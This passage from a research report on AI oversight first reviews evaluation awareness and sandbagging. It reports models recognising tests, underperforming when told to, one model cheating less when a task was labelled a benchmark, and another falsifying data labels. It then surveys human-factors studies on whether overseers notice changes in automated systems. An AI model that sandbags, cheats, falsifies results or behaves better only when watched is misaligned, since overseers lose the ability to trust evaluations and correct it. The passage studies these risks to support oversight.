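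Programming tests used to look less prone to deliberate underperformance. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* found that models sometimes wrote that they would underperform and then produced correct code. GPT-5.6 Sol fits that pattern, since it did not underperform on OpenAI's software test even when told to, but Astra did.

### How well current models recognise tests

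Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. To score a transcript, they asked a model up to five differently worded questions about it and took the share of answers that pointed to a test:

P(test) = (1/*K*) Σ *v*ₖ,

where *K* is the number of questions and *v*ₖ is 1 if the model's answer to question *k* was "test" and 0 if it was "real use". They then calculated how often a model gave a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. At each of the three companies with several models in the study, the newest did best.

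Some models scored up to 0.08 lower with a fixed set of question wordings than with wordings chosen for each model, so weak elicitation can make testers underestimate test awareness too. But a model that can recognise a test when asked about it may not think of it otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. This limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

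*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within months. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the findings come from the lab Neo Research, which tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

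Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also measured how often models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Astra did so in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. The share of samples in which a model recognises a test could be higher, because it may do so without writing it down.

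Anthropic also looks at internal activity. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, investigators linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't adjust the audit's results for it.

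More realistic tests can lower the rate of test awareness. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' real coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model, and 9.6% of the runs contained signs of test awareness. That is far below Apollo's figures but well above the 0.76% in the original sessions, and OpenAI's and Apollo's tests differ in much besides realism. When a judge model had to pick the genuine session from a pair, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

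### Whether test results are already affected

Sandbagging may be mostly a future risk, because a model that can hide an ability won't necessarily do so. OpenAI's most worrying results come from models instructed to underperform or avoid detection. When Astra was instructed to underperform but not to hide it, and knew that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the monitor caught it about as often as before. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research without being asked to.

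A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five changed how often they complied with requests by more than one percentage point when they seemed to be under observation. It also cites evidence that models react more to safety tests than to capability tests, so measurements of ability would be less affected.

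Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* argues that if a model fails tests of whether it can understand its own situation and get around oversight, it very probably cannot deceive its overseers. This is reasonable for a weak model but less reassuring for newer ones, which do better at related tasks. The argument also assumes that the model did not fail the tests on purpose.

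One reason to think test awareness already affects results is that some evaluators no longer trust their own tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable. Apollo did report results for Astra, but said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because of test awareness and partly because Apollo had only three days.

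There is also some evidence that models act on this awareness. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous researcher peralice, describes a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. But a developer that tested Fable 5.2 only in obvious benchmarks would have greatly underestimated how often it cheats.

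Almost all of this evidence concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. The closest thing to unprompted underperformance is Apollo's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs of a simulated research task. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Still, Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in September 2026 that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks. His job gives his view some weight, but the quoted remark comes without data.

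Test awareness therefore already makes tests of propensity less reliable. The evidence on capability tests shows that the best models could hide an ability and that their overseers might well miss it, but it doesn't show that any of these models has hidden a dangerous one. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and runs an audit that catches a sandbagging model one time in ten and never flags an honest one. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 9%.

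## Whether people notice that an automated system has changed

Overseers learn about an AI system by testing it and by working with it, but using a system regularly does not guarantee that they will notice when it changes. In experiments, airline pilots and users of face-recognition software often missed changes even when the relevant information was on their screens.

### How people form a mental model

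A mental model usually starts with instructions, which rarely cover everything. In *What's it doing now?*, a presentation on automation in Boeing airliners, Mumaw (2000) explained that pilots who moved to a highly automated aircraft learned only the basics in training and had to learn the rest on the job. This was hard because they had no teacher with them and the aircraft gave them little feedback about what the automation was doing. They learned a few procedures that worked, but didn't understand the automation in general well enough to predict what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

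People who start using a language model often have even less instruction, so they generalise from the answers they happen to see. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people do this. They asked participants to estimate the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task.

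For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would. Its predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A wrong answer to an easy question tended to lower people's estimate for a hard question, while a right answer changed it little. If people react to updates in the same way, they should notice a decline more readily than an improvement, because an improved model mostly produces right answers.

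People also judge a model's abilities as they would a person's. Someone who can solve hard mathematics problems can usually solve easier ones, but this is less reliable for a language model. One model in the study calculated an economic quantity correctly. People who saw that answer then thought the model more likely to get a basic arithmetic question right, but it got the question wrong.

To see which models misled people most, Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted estimates with the models' actual answers. Let *b* be a person's estimate that an answer will be right, and let *y* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for one answer is

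*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone who weighs mistakes this way should use the model only if *b* is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α is 1, and 99% when α is 99.

On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). At the higher threshold, the score depends almost entirely on whether people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. The researchers concluded that the largest models can make people overconfident. However, GPT-4 was only slightly worse than the other models at the 99% threshold, where the eight scores ranged from 0.379 to 0.392.

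People in this study saw a single answer before revising each estimate, while an overseer may see thousands. Later experiments let people learn over repeated trials. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people did ten trials each of grammar, travel and image questions. On each trial they saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which used the same three kinds of task, found that people changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence. If the evidence justified raising an estimate from 60% to 70%, a typical person would raise it to about 65%. After a system update, such a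 person would rely on the old system's record for longer than the evidence warranted.

More experience does not necessarily stop people from judging an AI agent by analogy with human skill, either. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Participants also tended to overestimate the agent's performance relative to their own. An overseer who thinks this way might overestimate what an agent can do in one field because it did well in another.

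People use human behaviour as a guide to an AI system's choices too. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. A safety team that misjudges a system's propensities in this way may leave an action unguarded because no sensible employee would take it.

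### Pilots and cockpit automation

Airline pilots get far more training than most people who supervise AI, and researchers have studied for decades how well pilots keep track of automation. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had 20 pilots each fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft, for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training for the 737-300.

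An aircraft's flight management system has many modes, each with its own rules for controlling speed, height or direction, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. Mode awareness is a person's ability to keep track of the current mode and anticipate what the automation will do next. Without it, pilots experience automation surprises, in which the aircraft does something they did not expect.

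Few of the pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse when Sarter and Woods asked about or simulated less common situations.

| What the pilot had to know | Pilots who knew it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| To disconnect the automatic throttle when abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Which two mode indications to expect during takeoff | 5 |
| The height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
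| All three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |

In the first of these situations, the automatic throttle would push the levers forward again after the pilot pulled them back, unless the pilot disconnected it. Sixteen pilots described a procedure that left it connected. One of the four who disconnected it thought this was standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed connected.

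These questions mostly tested knowledge, but one event directly tested whether pilots noticed a change. During the final descent, the simulator lost the glideslope, a radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and the symbols that depend on it disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise this, although they were looking at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time them precisely, but concluded that a disappearing symbol may be a poor warning.

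*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) describes a later experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens that recorded where pilots looked. Twenty pilots who flew only the Boeing 747-400 in their jobs flew a simulated one from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers put the aircraft into a mode that would keep it level when it was due to descend. Only four pilots made sure in time that it was in the right mode. Nine of the other 16 looked at the display that showed the wrong mode but did nothing about it. Many were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend.

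The nine pilots may not have taken in what the display showed, or they may not have known what that mode would do. In either case, displaying the information was not enough. Similarly, a safety team could read in a log that a coding agent had gained access to a new tool and still not realise what the agent could do with it.

Pilots' expectations also affect where they look. For *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) interviewed ten highly experienced pilots about difficult flights. They concluded that monitoring means comparing a display with the value the pilot expects. Suppose a pilot sets the altimeter to 30.22 inches of mercury when the actual air pressure is 29.22. The aircraft will be about 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter shows, but the altimeter will look normal. A pilot who has followed the weather and expects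 a pressure near 29.2 can catch the mistake.

An outdated belief can keep people from looking at the evidence that would correct it. For example, engineers who think an agent cannot reach the internet have little reason to check its network traffic, which would show that it can.

### Systems that act without being asked

Sarter and Woods explain why automation is harder to track when it acts more independently. Older systems changed mode only when a person gave them a command, so losing track of the mode usually caused trouble only if the pilot then did something. Newer systems also change mode when they reach a programmed altitude, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits, so a pilot can make a serious mistake by doing nothing. For example, if a pilot asks for too steep a climb, the 737-300's system switches to another mode to maintain a safe speed.

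Delay adds to the difficulty, because a pilot may enter an instruction early in the flight and see its effects much later, when it is harder to connect the two. Two pilots can also enter instructions into the same system, and each may not know everything the other has done.

A crash at Bangalore in 1990 shows how a small, unexpected mode change can become dangerous. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude set earlier, the selection also activated a descent mode that set the engines to idle and ignored the programmed altitude limits. The pilot probably did not know the aircraft was that close, and so had no reason to expect a new mode or check for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

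A coding agent has several of the same features. It can work for hours after one instruction, choose its own steps, and act on permissions from several engineers who may not know what the others decided. Its overseers have no full equivalent of a pilot's cockpit display and manuals. The display names the active mode, and the manuals generally describe what each mode does, although the 737 MAX's manuals left out MCAS.

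### An experiment with silent updates

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice when the underlying model is replaced, rather than when only the mode changes. They recruited 252 people online to identify portraits from the American Civil War. For each portrait, face-recognition software returned a ranked list of similar faces, and the participant looked for other photographs of the same person.

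Each participant did eight searches. Each search used either a model that Microsoft had released in 2017 or its 2021 successor, chosen at random, and participants were not told which. After every search except the first, they judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search, which produced 1,764 comparisons.

The old model returned an average of 378 faces per search, while the new one returned only 20. Participants could see the number of results and the waiting times for both searches side by side. In some groups, the researchers also added a 12-second delay to one of the models.

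Even so, participants were right in only 48.87% of comparisons, about what they would have achieved by guessing. They noticed 56.98% of real changes but recognised only 38.38% of the cases in which the model had stayed the same. This means they reported a change slightly more often when the model had stayed the same (about 62% of cases) than when it had changed. Given these percentages, about 56% of the comparisons must have involved a real change, so participants would have done better by answering "changed" every time.

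Neither the number of results nor the waiting time had a clear effect on these judgements. Participants relied mainly on how accurate each search had seemed, although the paper is inconsistent about the direction of that effect. One participant saw the same two matches in consecutive searches and wrongly took this as a sign that the model had not changed. Another thought that a new model was taking ethnic features into account, when the model was the same.

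| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the software found in the researchers' benchmark | 54% | 76% |
| Participants' rating of its accuracy, from −100 to 100 | 18.32 | 33.62 |
| Matches in the search results that participants identified (recall) | 56.05% | 62.64% |
| Photographs participants accepted that were true matches (precision) | 80.59% | 81.10% |
| Photographs participants wrongly accepted when the results held no match | 25.4% | 27.5% |

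Participants did not know which model they were using and could not say when it had changed, but they still responded to the new model's better results and rated it as more accurate. They also spent about 17 seconds less on each search with it, and the odds that they accepted a photograph as a match were 46% higher.

Mohanty and colleagues describe the improvement in participants' own performance as minimal, since recall rose by less than seven points and precision barely changed. This probably understates how much the new model helped, because recall here counts only the matches that were in the search results, and in the benchmark the new model found more of the matches that existed. Participants may have identified more people overall than the rise in recall suggests.

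Participants behaved almost the same whether or not they thought the model had changed. When they thought it had, they scrolled through about two more results, but they did not make more comparisons or spend more time on the search. Suspecting an update does little to help an overseer who keeps checking the system in the same way.

The experiment was short, and the participants were not experts in historical photographs. Most consecutive searches used different portraits, so participants could not easily tell whether the results differed because of the model or the portrait. Overseers of an AI system have the same problem when its tasks vary from day to day. People might learn what each model's results look like with longer use, but participants showed no improvement over the seven comparisons.

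### Users who knew about the update

The second study followed ten active users of *Civil War Photo Sleuth*, a website for identifying people in old photographs. In April 2023 the site added the new model alongside the old one, with a button for switching between them. Users could see from the labels which model was which, but not how the models differed. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photographs with both models and kept a diary.

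Seven of the ten users generally preferred the new model. They chose it for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both for the remaining 19. Some liked the new model's shorter lists, while others preferred to browse through hundreds of faces. One user found a match near the top of the old model's results that the new model missed.

Their explanations of the models conflicted:

- One user thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths. Another thought the old one considered a wider range of features.
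- Two users believed the old model paid particular attention to soldiers' caps.
- One concluded that the new model could read words attached to the photographs as well as compare faces.
- Some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time to retrieve results. One of them gave its longer lists as the reason.

Ten people are too few to show how common such theories are, and all of them already knew the website well. But their diaries show that people can know an update has happened and still form a wrong theory about what it changed. That theory can then guide later decisions. A user who thinks a model reads captions may trust a match because the caption seems to support it. A safety team that wrongly attributes an agent's better results to a new tool might think it can restore the old limits by removing the tool.

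### Reports from drivers and other users

Outside experiments, people sometimes notice updates, particularly when a system does something alarming or stops doing what they want. Mohanty and colleagues cite a driver whose Tesla swerved towards a highway median at high speed after the company released a new test version of its driving software in September 2023. The driver had to take over to avoid a crash. Other drivers reported similar problems, and there was widespread confusion about what had changed. Users of the companion chatbot Replika also protested when updates altered how it talked to them.

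These reports cannot show how many updates people miss, because people complain only about changes they notice. The reports also tend to involve obvious changes. The driver could tell from the swerve that something was wrong, but a small improvement in how the car handled junctions might have gone unnoticed for weeks.

A gradual or modest change is hard to detect, even for someone who keeps careful records. Suppose a doctor checks 20 of a diagnostic system's answers each week, and an update lowers its accuracy from 90% to 85%. The doctor should now see an average of three errors a week instead of two. But the old version would also have made three or more errors in about one week in three, by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the doctor would need to check about 250 cases, which would take roughly three months. It could take longer if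 the correct diagnosis becomes clear only after further tests.

The same calculation helps explain the false alarms in the face-recognition experiment. A system's results vary even when the system stays the same, and people who judge from one or two cases often mistake that variation for a change.

### Tired observers and rare failures

People also miss changes because they cannot watch closely for long. Mumaw and Billman report that performance on a monitoring task can decline within 15 minutes. People cope by taking mental breaks, so a pilot may be looking at the instruments while thinking about a holiday. Pilots can hold back such thoughts during a short, important period that they expect, such as a planned change of altitude, but people cannot prepare in this way for an unannounced update.

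People can also miss changes when they concentrate on one task. In an experiment that Mumaw and Billman cite, people followed part of the action in a video, and almost half could fail to notice something unexpected in the same place, such as a gorilla walking through. Similarly, a reviewer checking an agent's code for bugs may overlook a command that shows a new ability, because the command is unrelated to the bugs.

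The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an industry and government group, analysed 18 incidents in which crews lost track of what their aircraft was doing. In every one, the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path beforehand, sometimes because they had chosen to do something else, such as paperwork. Mumaw and Billman also list poor warnings and a poor understanding of the automation as causes, and better concentration would not have fixed these.

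Sarter and Woods found that gaps in pilots' knowledge stayed hidden because the situations that would expose them were rare. Pilots relied on a few familiar methods that worked on ordinary flights, so they seldom had to use the parts of the system they did not understand. In the simulator, they made more mistakes, and more serious ones, than earlier surveys of pilots had suggested. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

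Overseers of AI agents can build up the same false confidence, especially if they see only a sample of the work. Anthropic's figure of about thirty session summaries reviewed by people each week, mentioned earlier, gives a sense of scale. Suppose an agent uses a new ability in one session out of 500, and reviewers pick 30 sessions a week at random. The chance that a given week's sample includes such a session is

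1 − (1 − 1/500)^30 ≈ 6%.

A session showing the new ability would take about 17 weeks, on average, to reach the reviewers, and they would still have to recognise it. An automated monitor that selected unusual sessions for them could shorten the wait considerably if its designers had thought to look for that ability.

### Changed reliability and new abilities

Most of this research tests whether people notice when a system becomes more or less reliable at a task they already give it, or when it enters a mode its makers designed. None of the experiments described here gave a system a new and possibly dangerous ability and then checked whether its overseers noticed.

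People can respond to a change in a system's reliability without recognising its cause, because the change affects their ordinary work. Participants in the face-recognition experiment rated the better model more highly and spent less time on its results. Overseers have no such change to respond to when a system gains an ability but doesn't use it, like the coding agent in the earlier example, which can now escape its sandbox but keeps writing the same kind of code.

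Once an agent uses a dangerous ability, however, that ability could be easier to notice than a small change in accuracy. Someone who cannot tell 85% accuracy from 90% might still notice that an agent had opened a connection it previously could not open. The 57% detection rate from the face-recognition experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often overseers would notice such an event. But they would notice it only after the agent had acted, which may be too late to prevent harm.

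In a closer test, people would supervise an agent through several days of realistic work, and the experimenters would give it a new ability partway through without telling the supervisors. The experimenters could then record whether they noticed, and whether they changed the agent's permissions before it used the ability to do something harmful.

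## What corrects people's outdated beliefs

An overseer who misses a change in an AI system may still correct their outdated belief later. Researchers have tested four remedies: experience with the system, advance information about its limits, notices that it has changed, and updates designed so that what users have already learned stays true. The experiments mostly involve cars, games or simple sorting tasks, and usually measure whether people rely on a system when they should.

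### Learning from experience

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a speed the driver chooses and slows it to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. In an experiment published in 2013, Beggiato and Krems gave 51 drivers one of three descriptions of the same system. One group read a correct description, another read one that left out the system's problems, and the third read about the real problems and some that never occurred. Each group of 17 then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

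Drivers corrected the mistaken beliefs that their experience contradicted. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that the mental models of both misinformed groups became more like the correctly informed group's.

The drivers also had a visual task during each drive, and those who expected trouble did less of it. Correctly informed drivers cut back when a difficult situation arose, while drivers who had read the idealised description cut back only after a failure had surprised them once. Learning from a failure is acceptable in a simulator, but it offers no protection if the first failure causes harm.

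Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers and, from a lower starting point, among those who had read about imaginary problems. In the idealised group it fell from drive to drive and did not recover, even as those drivers came to understand the system better. All the groups used the same cruise control, so the surprise itself seems to have reduced trust. An overseer who reacts this way to an AI system might reject good work long after learning which work to check.

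*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* describes drivers who understood the system more accurately after it failed but trusted it as much as before.

Drivers learn more slowly from ordinary ownership than from a simulator with planned problems. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed 37 people for six months after they bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The owners took the same knowledge test six times and rated their confidence in each true-or-false answer.

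| Average score | At the start | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about what the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Questions about its limits | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence in their answers | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Only the rise in confidence was statistically clear. Most of the questions were true-or-false, so a score of 66% on the system's limits is unimpressive after half a year of driving.

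Twelve of the 37 owners ended with weak knowledge and high confidence. They scored 67% on the whole test, slightly less than at the start, while their confidence rose by 18.5 points to about 90%. The researchers formed this group using the final scores, so anyone who happened to do badly on the last test was more likely to be included, which exaggerates the lack of progress. Still, such people are the least likely to look for their own mistakes. A safety team that has worked with an agent for six months may feel much surer of the agent's limits without knowing them much better.

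### Warnings about failures that never come

Drivers in the simulator tended to forget problems they had read about but never experienced. By the second drive, those who had read about imaginary problems were already paying less attention in the situations where they had expected those problems.

Forgetting was harmless there, because the problems did not exist. But in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) found that drivers also tended to forget real limits that they had read about but did not encounter. Fifteen drivers read the owner's manual and then drove a real car with adaptive cruise control along the same route ten times in two months. They learned quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel.

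Uneventful drives do little to help a driver tell a false warning from a true warning about a rare failure, because most drives are uneventful in either case. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 50% chance that a warning is true, and that the failure, if real, occurs on one drive in 1,000. After 100 uneventful drives, the driver should still think the chance is about 47.5%, so those drives give little reason to dismiss the warning.

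This need not conflict with the earlier finding that people change their beliefs about an AI only about half as far as they should. In those experiments, people saw an answer and learned whether it was right. The drivers had no new fact to weigh, and probably stopped thinking about a warning they never needed.

Experience is a poor way to learn about rare and severe failures, because people seldom encounter them, forget the warnings in the meantime, and may first encounter one as an accident. Overseers of a coding agent face the same conditions if someone warns them that it could misuse a credential and they then see hundreds of clean sessions. The staff in Carlucci and colleagues' scenario make the mistake of relying on experience when they delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything.

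Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of the system's limits periodically, for example on the car's display. Another option is to expose drivers to rare events deliberately. *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023), from the US road-safety charity AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, describes a simulator study of 16 people who had never used adaptive cruise control, an advanced driver assistance system (ADAS). Over four weekly sessions, one group faced only routine difficulties, such as a slow vehicle ahead. The other group also faced rare ones, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes. The first group needed all four sessions to understand the system as well as the second group did after one.

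Sixteen drivers are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, but the method would be easy to adapt. A company could have its safety team watch an agent break out of a replica of its sandbox, so that the team has seen this failure before facing a real one.

### Describing a system's weaknesses

Training can teach people about failures they have not yet encountered. In an earlier AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety study, one group of drivers scored 93% on a test of how adaptive cruise control works and another scored 66%. Carney and colleagues compared both groups with 27 drivers from their own study who had owned their cars for six months, using the same simulated emergencies. When the car came up behind a slow motorcycle that the system did not detect, the well-informed drivers reacted faster than both the owners and the poorly informed drivers. In two other situations, the owners' reaction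 times were not clearly different from the well-informed group's. The earlier study used screening as well as training to form its groups, so the selection of drivers may explain some of the advantage.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short descriptions of where an AI system goes wrong. In the study, 225 people recruited online each classified 30 items. Some worked alone, and some saw an AI's answers. Others saw the answers and also got a description whenever an item belonged to a type the AI handled badly. A typical description gave the model's accuracy for that type of item as 20%.

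The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could decide in advance which items it would get wrong. It was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only 3 of the 10 that came with descriptions. The researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on 73% of the 30 items.

| Task | Overall accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with working alone | Accuracy on the described items, compared with seeing only the AI's answer |
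|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Higher | No clear difference |
| Labelling satellite images | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Identifying birds | Higher | Higher for one of two pairs of species |

Descriptions of the AI helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker. People could tell the birds apart on their own, did worse when they saw the AI's mistaken answers, and recovered when a description warned them about those answers. With satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate alone, so the AI could add little.

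The fake reviews show that people may not know how to use a correct warning. Each review was either genuine or fake, so if an AI is right 20% of the time, choosing the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Participants who saw the 20% figure did not do clearly better on those reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions gave them too little to act on.

Even in the two tasks where descriptions seemed to help, overall accuracy was not clearly higher than with the AI's answers alone. Part of the apparent gain came from people relying on the AI more for items without a description. That is sensible if the descriptions cover all of the AI's weaknesses, but after an update they may not, and users would then take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with each new model, but their experiment did not include an update.

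Explaining how a system works, rather than where it fails, can backfire. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some suggestions to see whether people would catch them.

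The people who watched the longer video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Everyone had noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes, so ignorance of the problem does not explain the extra errors. The researchers think understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

This finding needs to be replicated. A pilot with eight people found the opposite effect, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by those given the fuller explanation and 22% of those accepted by the others. In the main study, the two groups also asked for, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates. The finding does at least show that a good score on a test of understanding doesn't prove good oversight.

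### Notices and demonstrations of change

Users who are notified that a system has changed may still not know whether it got better or worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether demonstrations help them tell. The 280 participants coached an agent, a simple program that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, they corrected its moves, and the software then proposed replacing it with whichever of several ready-made versions best matched their corrections.

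One group received the new version automatically and read only that the agent had been updated. The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw them on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

The choice of board mattered most when the new version was worse overall. People who saw the board with the largest difference made the right choice in 72.7% of these cases, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the familiar board. The second group accepted more than half of the harmful updates, although the researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse. Their corrections had often improved the agent's play on the familiar board, so they didn't see that it had become worse on others.

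The group that received only notices ended with the weakest agents, which scored 8.11 on average, compared with 9.77 for the group that saw the largest differences. But people in the notice group could not reject an update, so their result shows what happens when a system changes automatically and nobody can reverse the change, rather than how well they would have judged an update.

Users' opinions were a poor guide to which demonstration worked. The familiar board got the highest rating for showing how feedback had changed the agent, and overall satisfaction was about the same in all three groups. Cabrera and colleagues likewise found that descriptions did not change how much people said they trusted the AI. A company that surveys its staff about an update notice could easily keep a version they like but that doesn't help them.

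Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they had a score for every outcome and could run both versions on many boards. A general-purpose model has no such list of situations, so its developer has to discover which tasks the two versions perform differently on, and the largest difference may be on a task that nobody has tried.

Frequent notices also lose their effect. Cabrera and colleagues limited their descriptions to a third of the items partly because people who constantly see alerts begin to ignore them. Reporting only changes above a certain threshold, as Ferrario and Hatherley propose, would reduce this problem. A notice with no details may even increase trust without good reason. Solomon and colleagues cite evidence that just telling users about an update can help restore their trust after a system has failed, but such a notice contains no evidence that the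 update fixed anything.

Public announcements are even harder to rely on, because providers also use them to promote their products. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about new conversational models, recommends that companies announce only capabilities that users can access at launch. It also recommends keeping established models available during a transition, which would let an overseer run the old and new versions on the same work. However, the participants in the Mohanty studies who could do this still formed conflicting theories about what had changed.

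### Updates that preserve what users have learned

Developers can also try to make relearning unnecessary. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) borrowed the idea of backward compatibility from software engineering, where a compatible update still works with older programs. They call an update compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the system and the old version was right. Because developers cannot track what each user believes, the paper also gives a stricter definition that covers all users, which requires the new version to be right in every case that the old version got right.

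Few updates meet that standard, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes:

compatibility score = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

Suppose the old version is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 85, but the new version gets ten of the original 80 wrong. The compatibility score is 70/80, or 87.5%. The new version is more accurate, but a user who keeps trusting it wherever the old version was right will encounter ten new errors.

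To measure the effect on people, the researchers built a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if wrong. Workers could instead have the game compute the correct answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was initially right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer would break even on average. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed, for example on objects that were both blue and square.

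Before the update, a worker who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would earn 80 × 4 cents, or $3.20, on 100 objects. If the worker kept the same habits after the update, the 70 right answers would earn $2.80 and the ten new errors would cost $1.60, leaving $1.20. Learning the new pattern perfectly would raise earnings to $3.40. The update therefore adds at most 20 cents per 100 objects, and costs the worker $2 per 100 objects until they adapt.

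In the experiment, each worker judged 150 objects with help from an AI called Marvin. For some workers, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. These teams did better than teams whose AI had not improved if the update only removed errors, but worse if it introduced new kinds of error. After an update that introduced new errors, performance fell and then stabilised as workers relearned Marvin's pattern of errors. It helped that they saw results immediately and were penalised heavily for every new mistake.

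An updated model is not automatically compatible with the one it replaces. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more data performed better in every test, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Many routine updates are smaller than this one, so they may disrupt less.

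The researchers then changed the training. A model normally learns by reducing its loss, *L*, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. They added a second penalty:

total loss = *L* + λ*D*,

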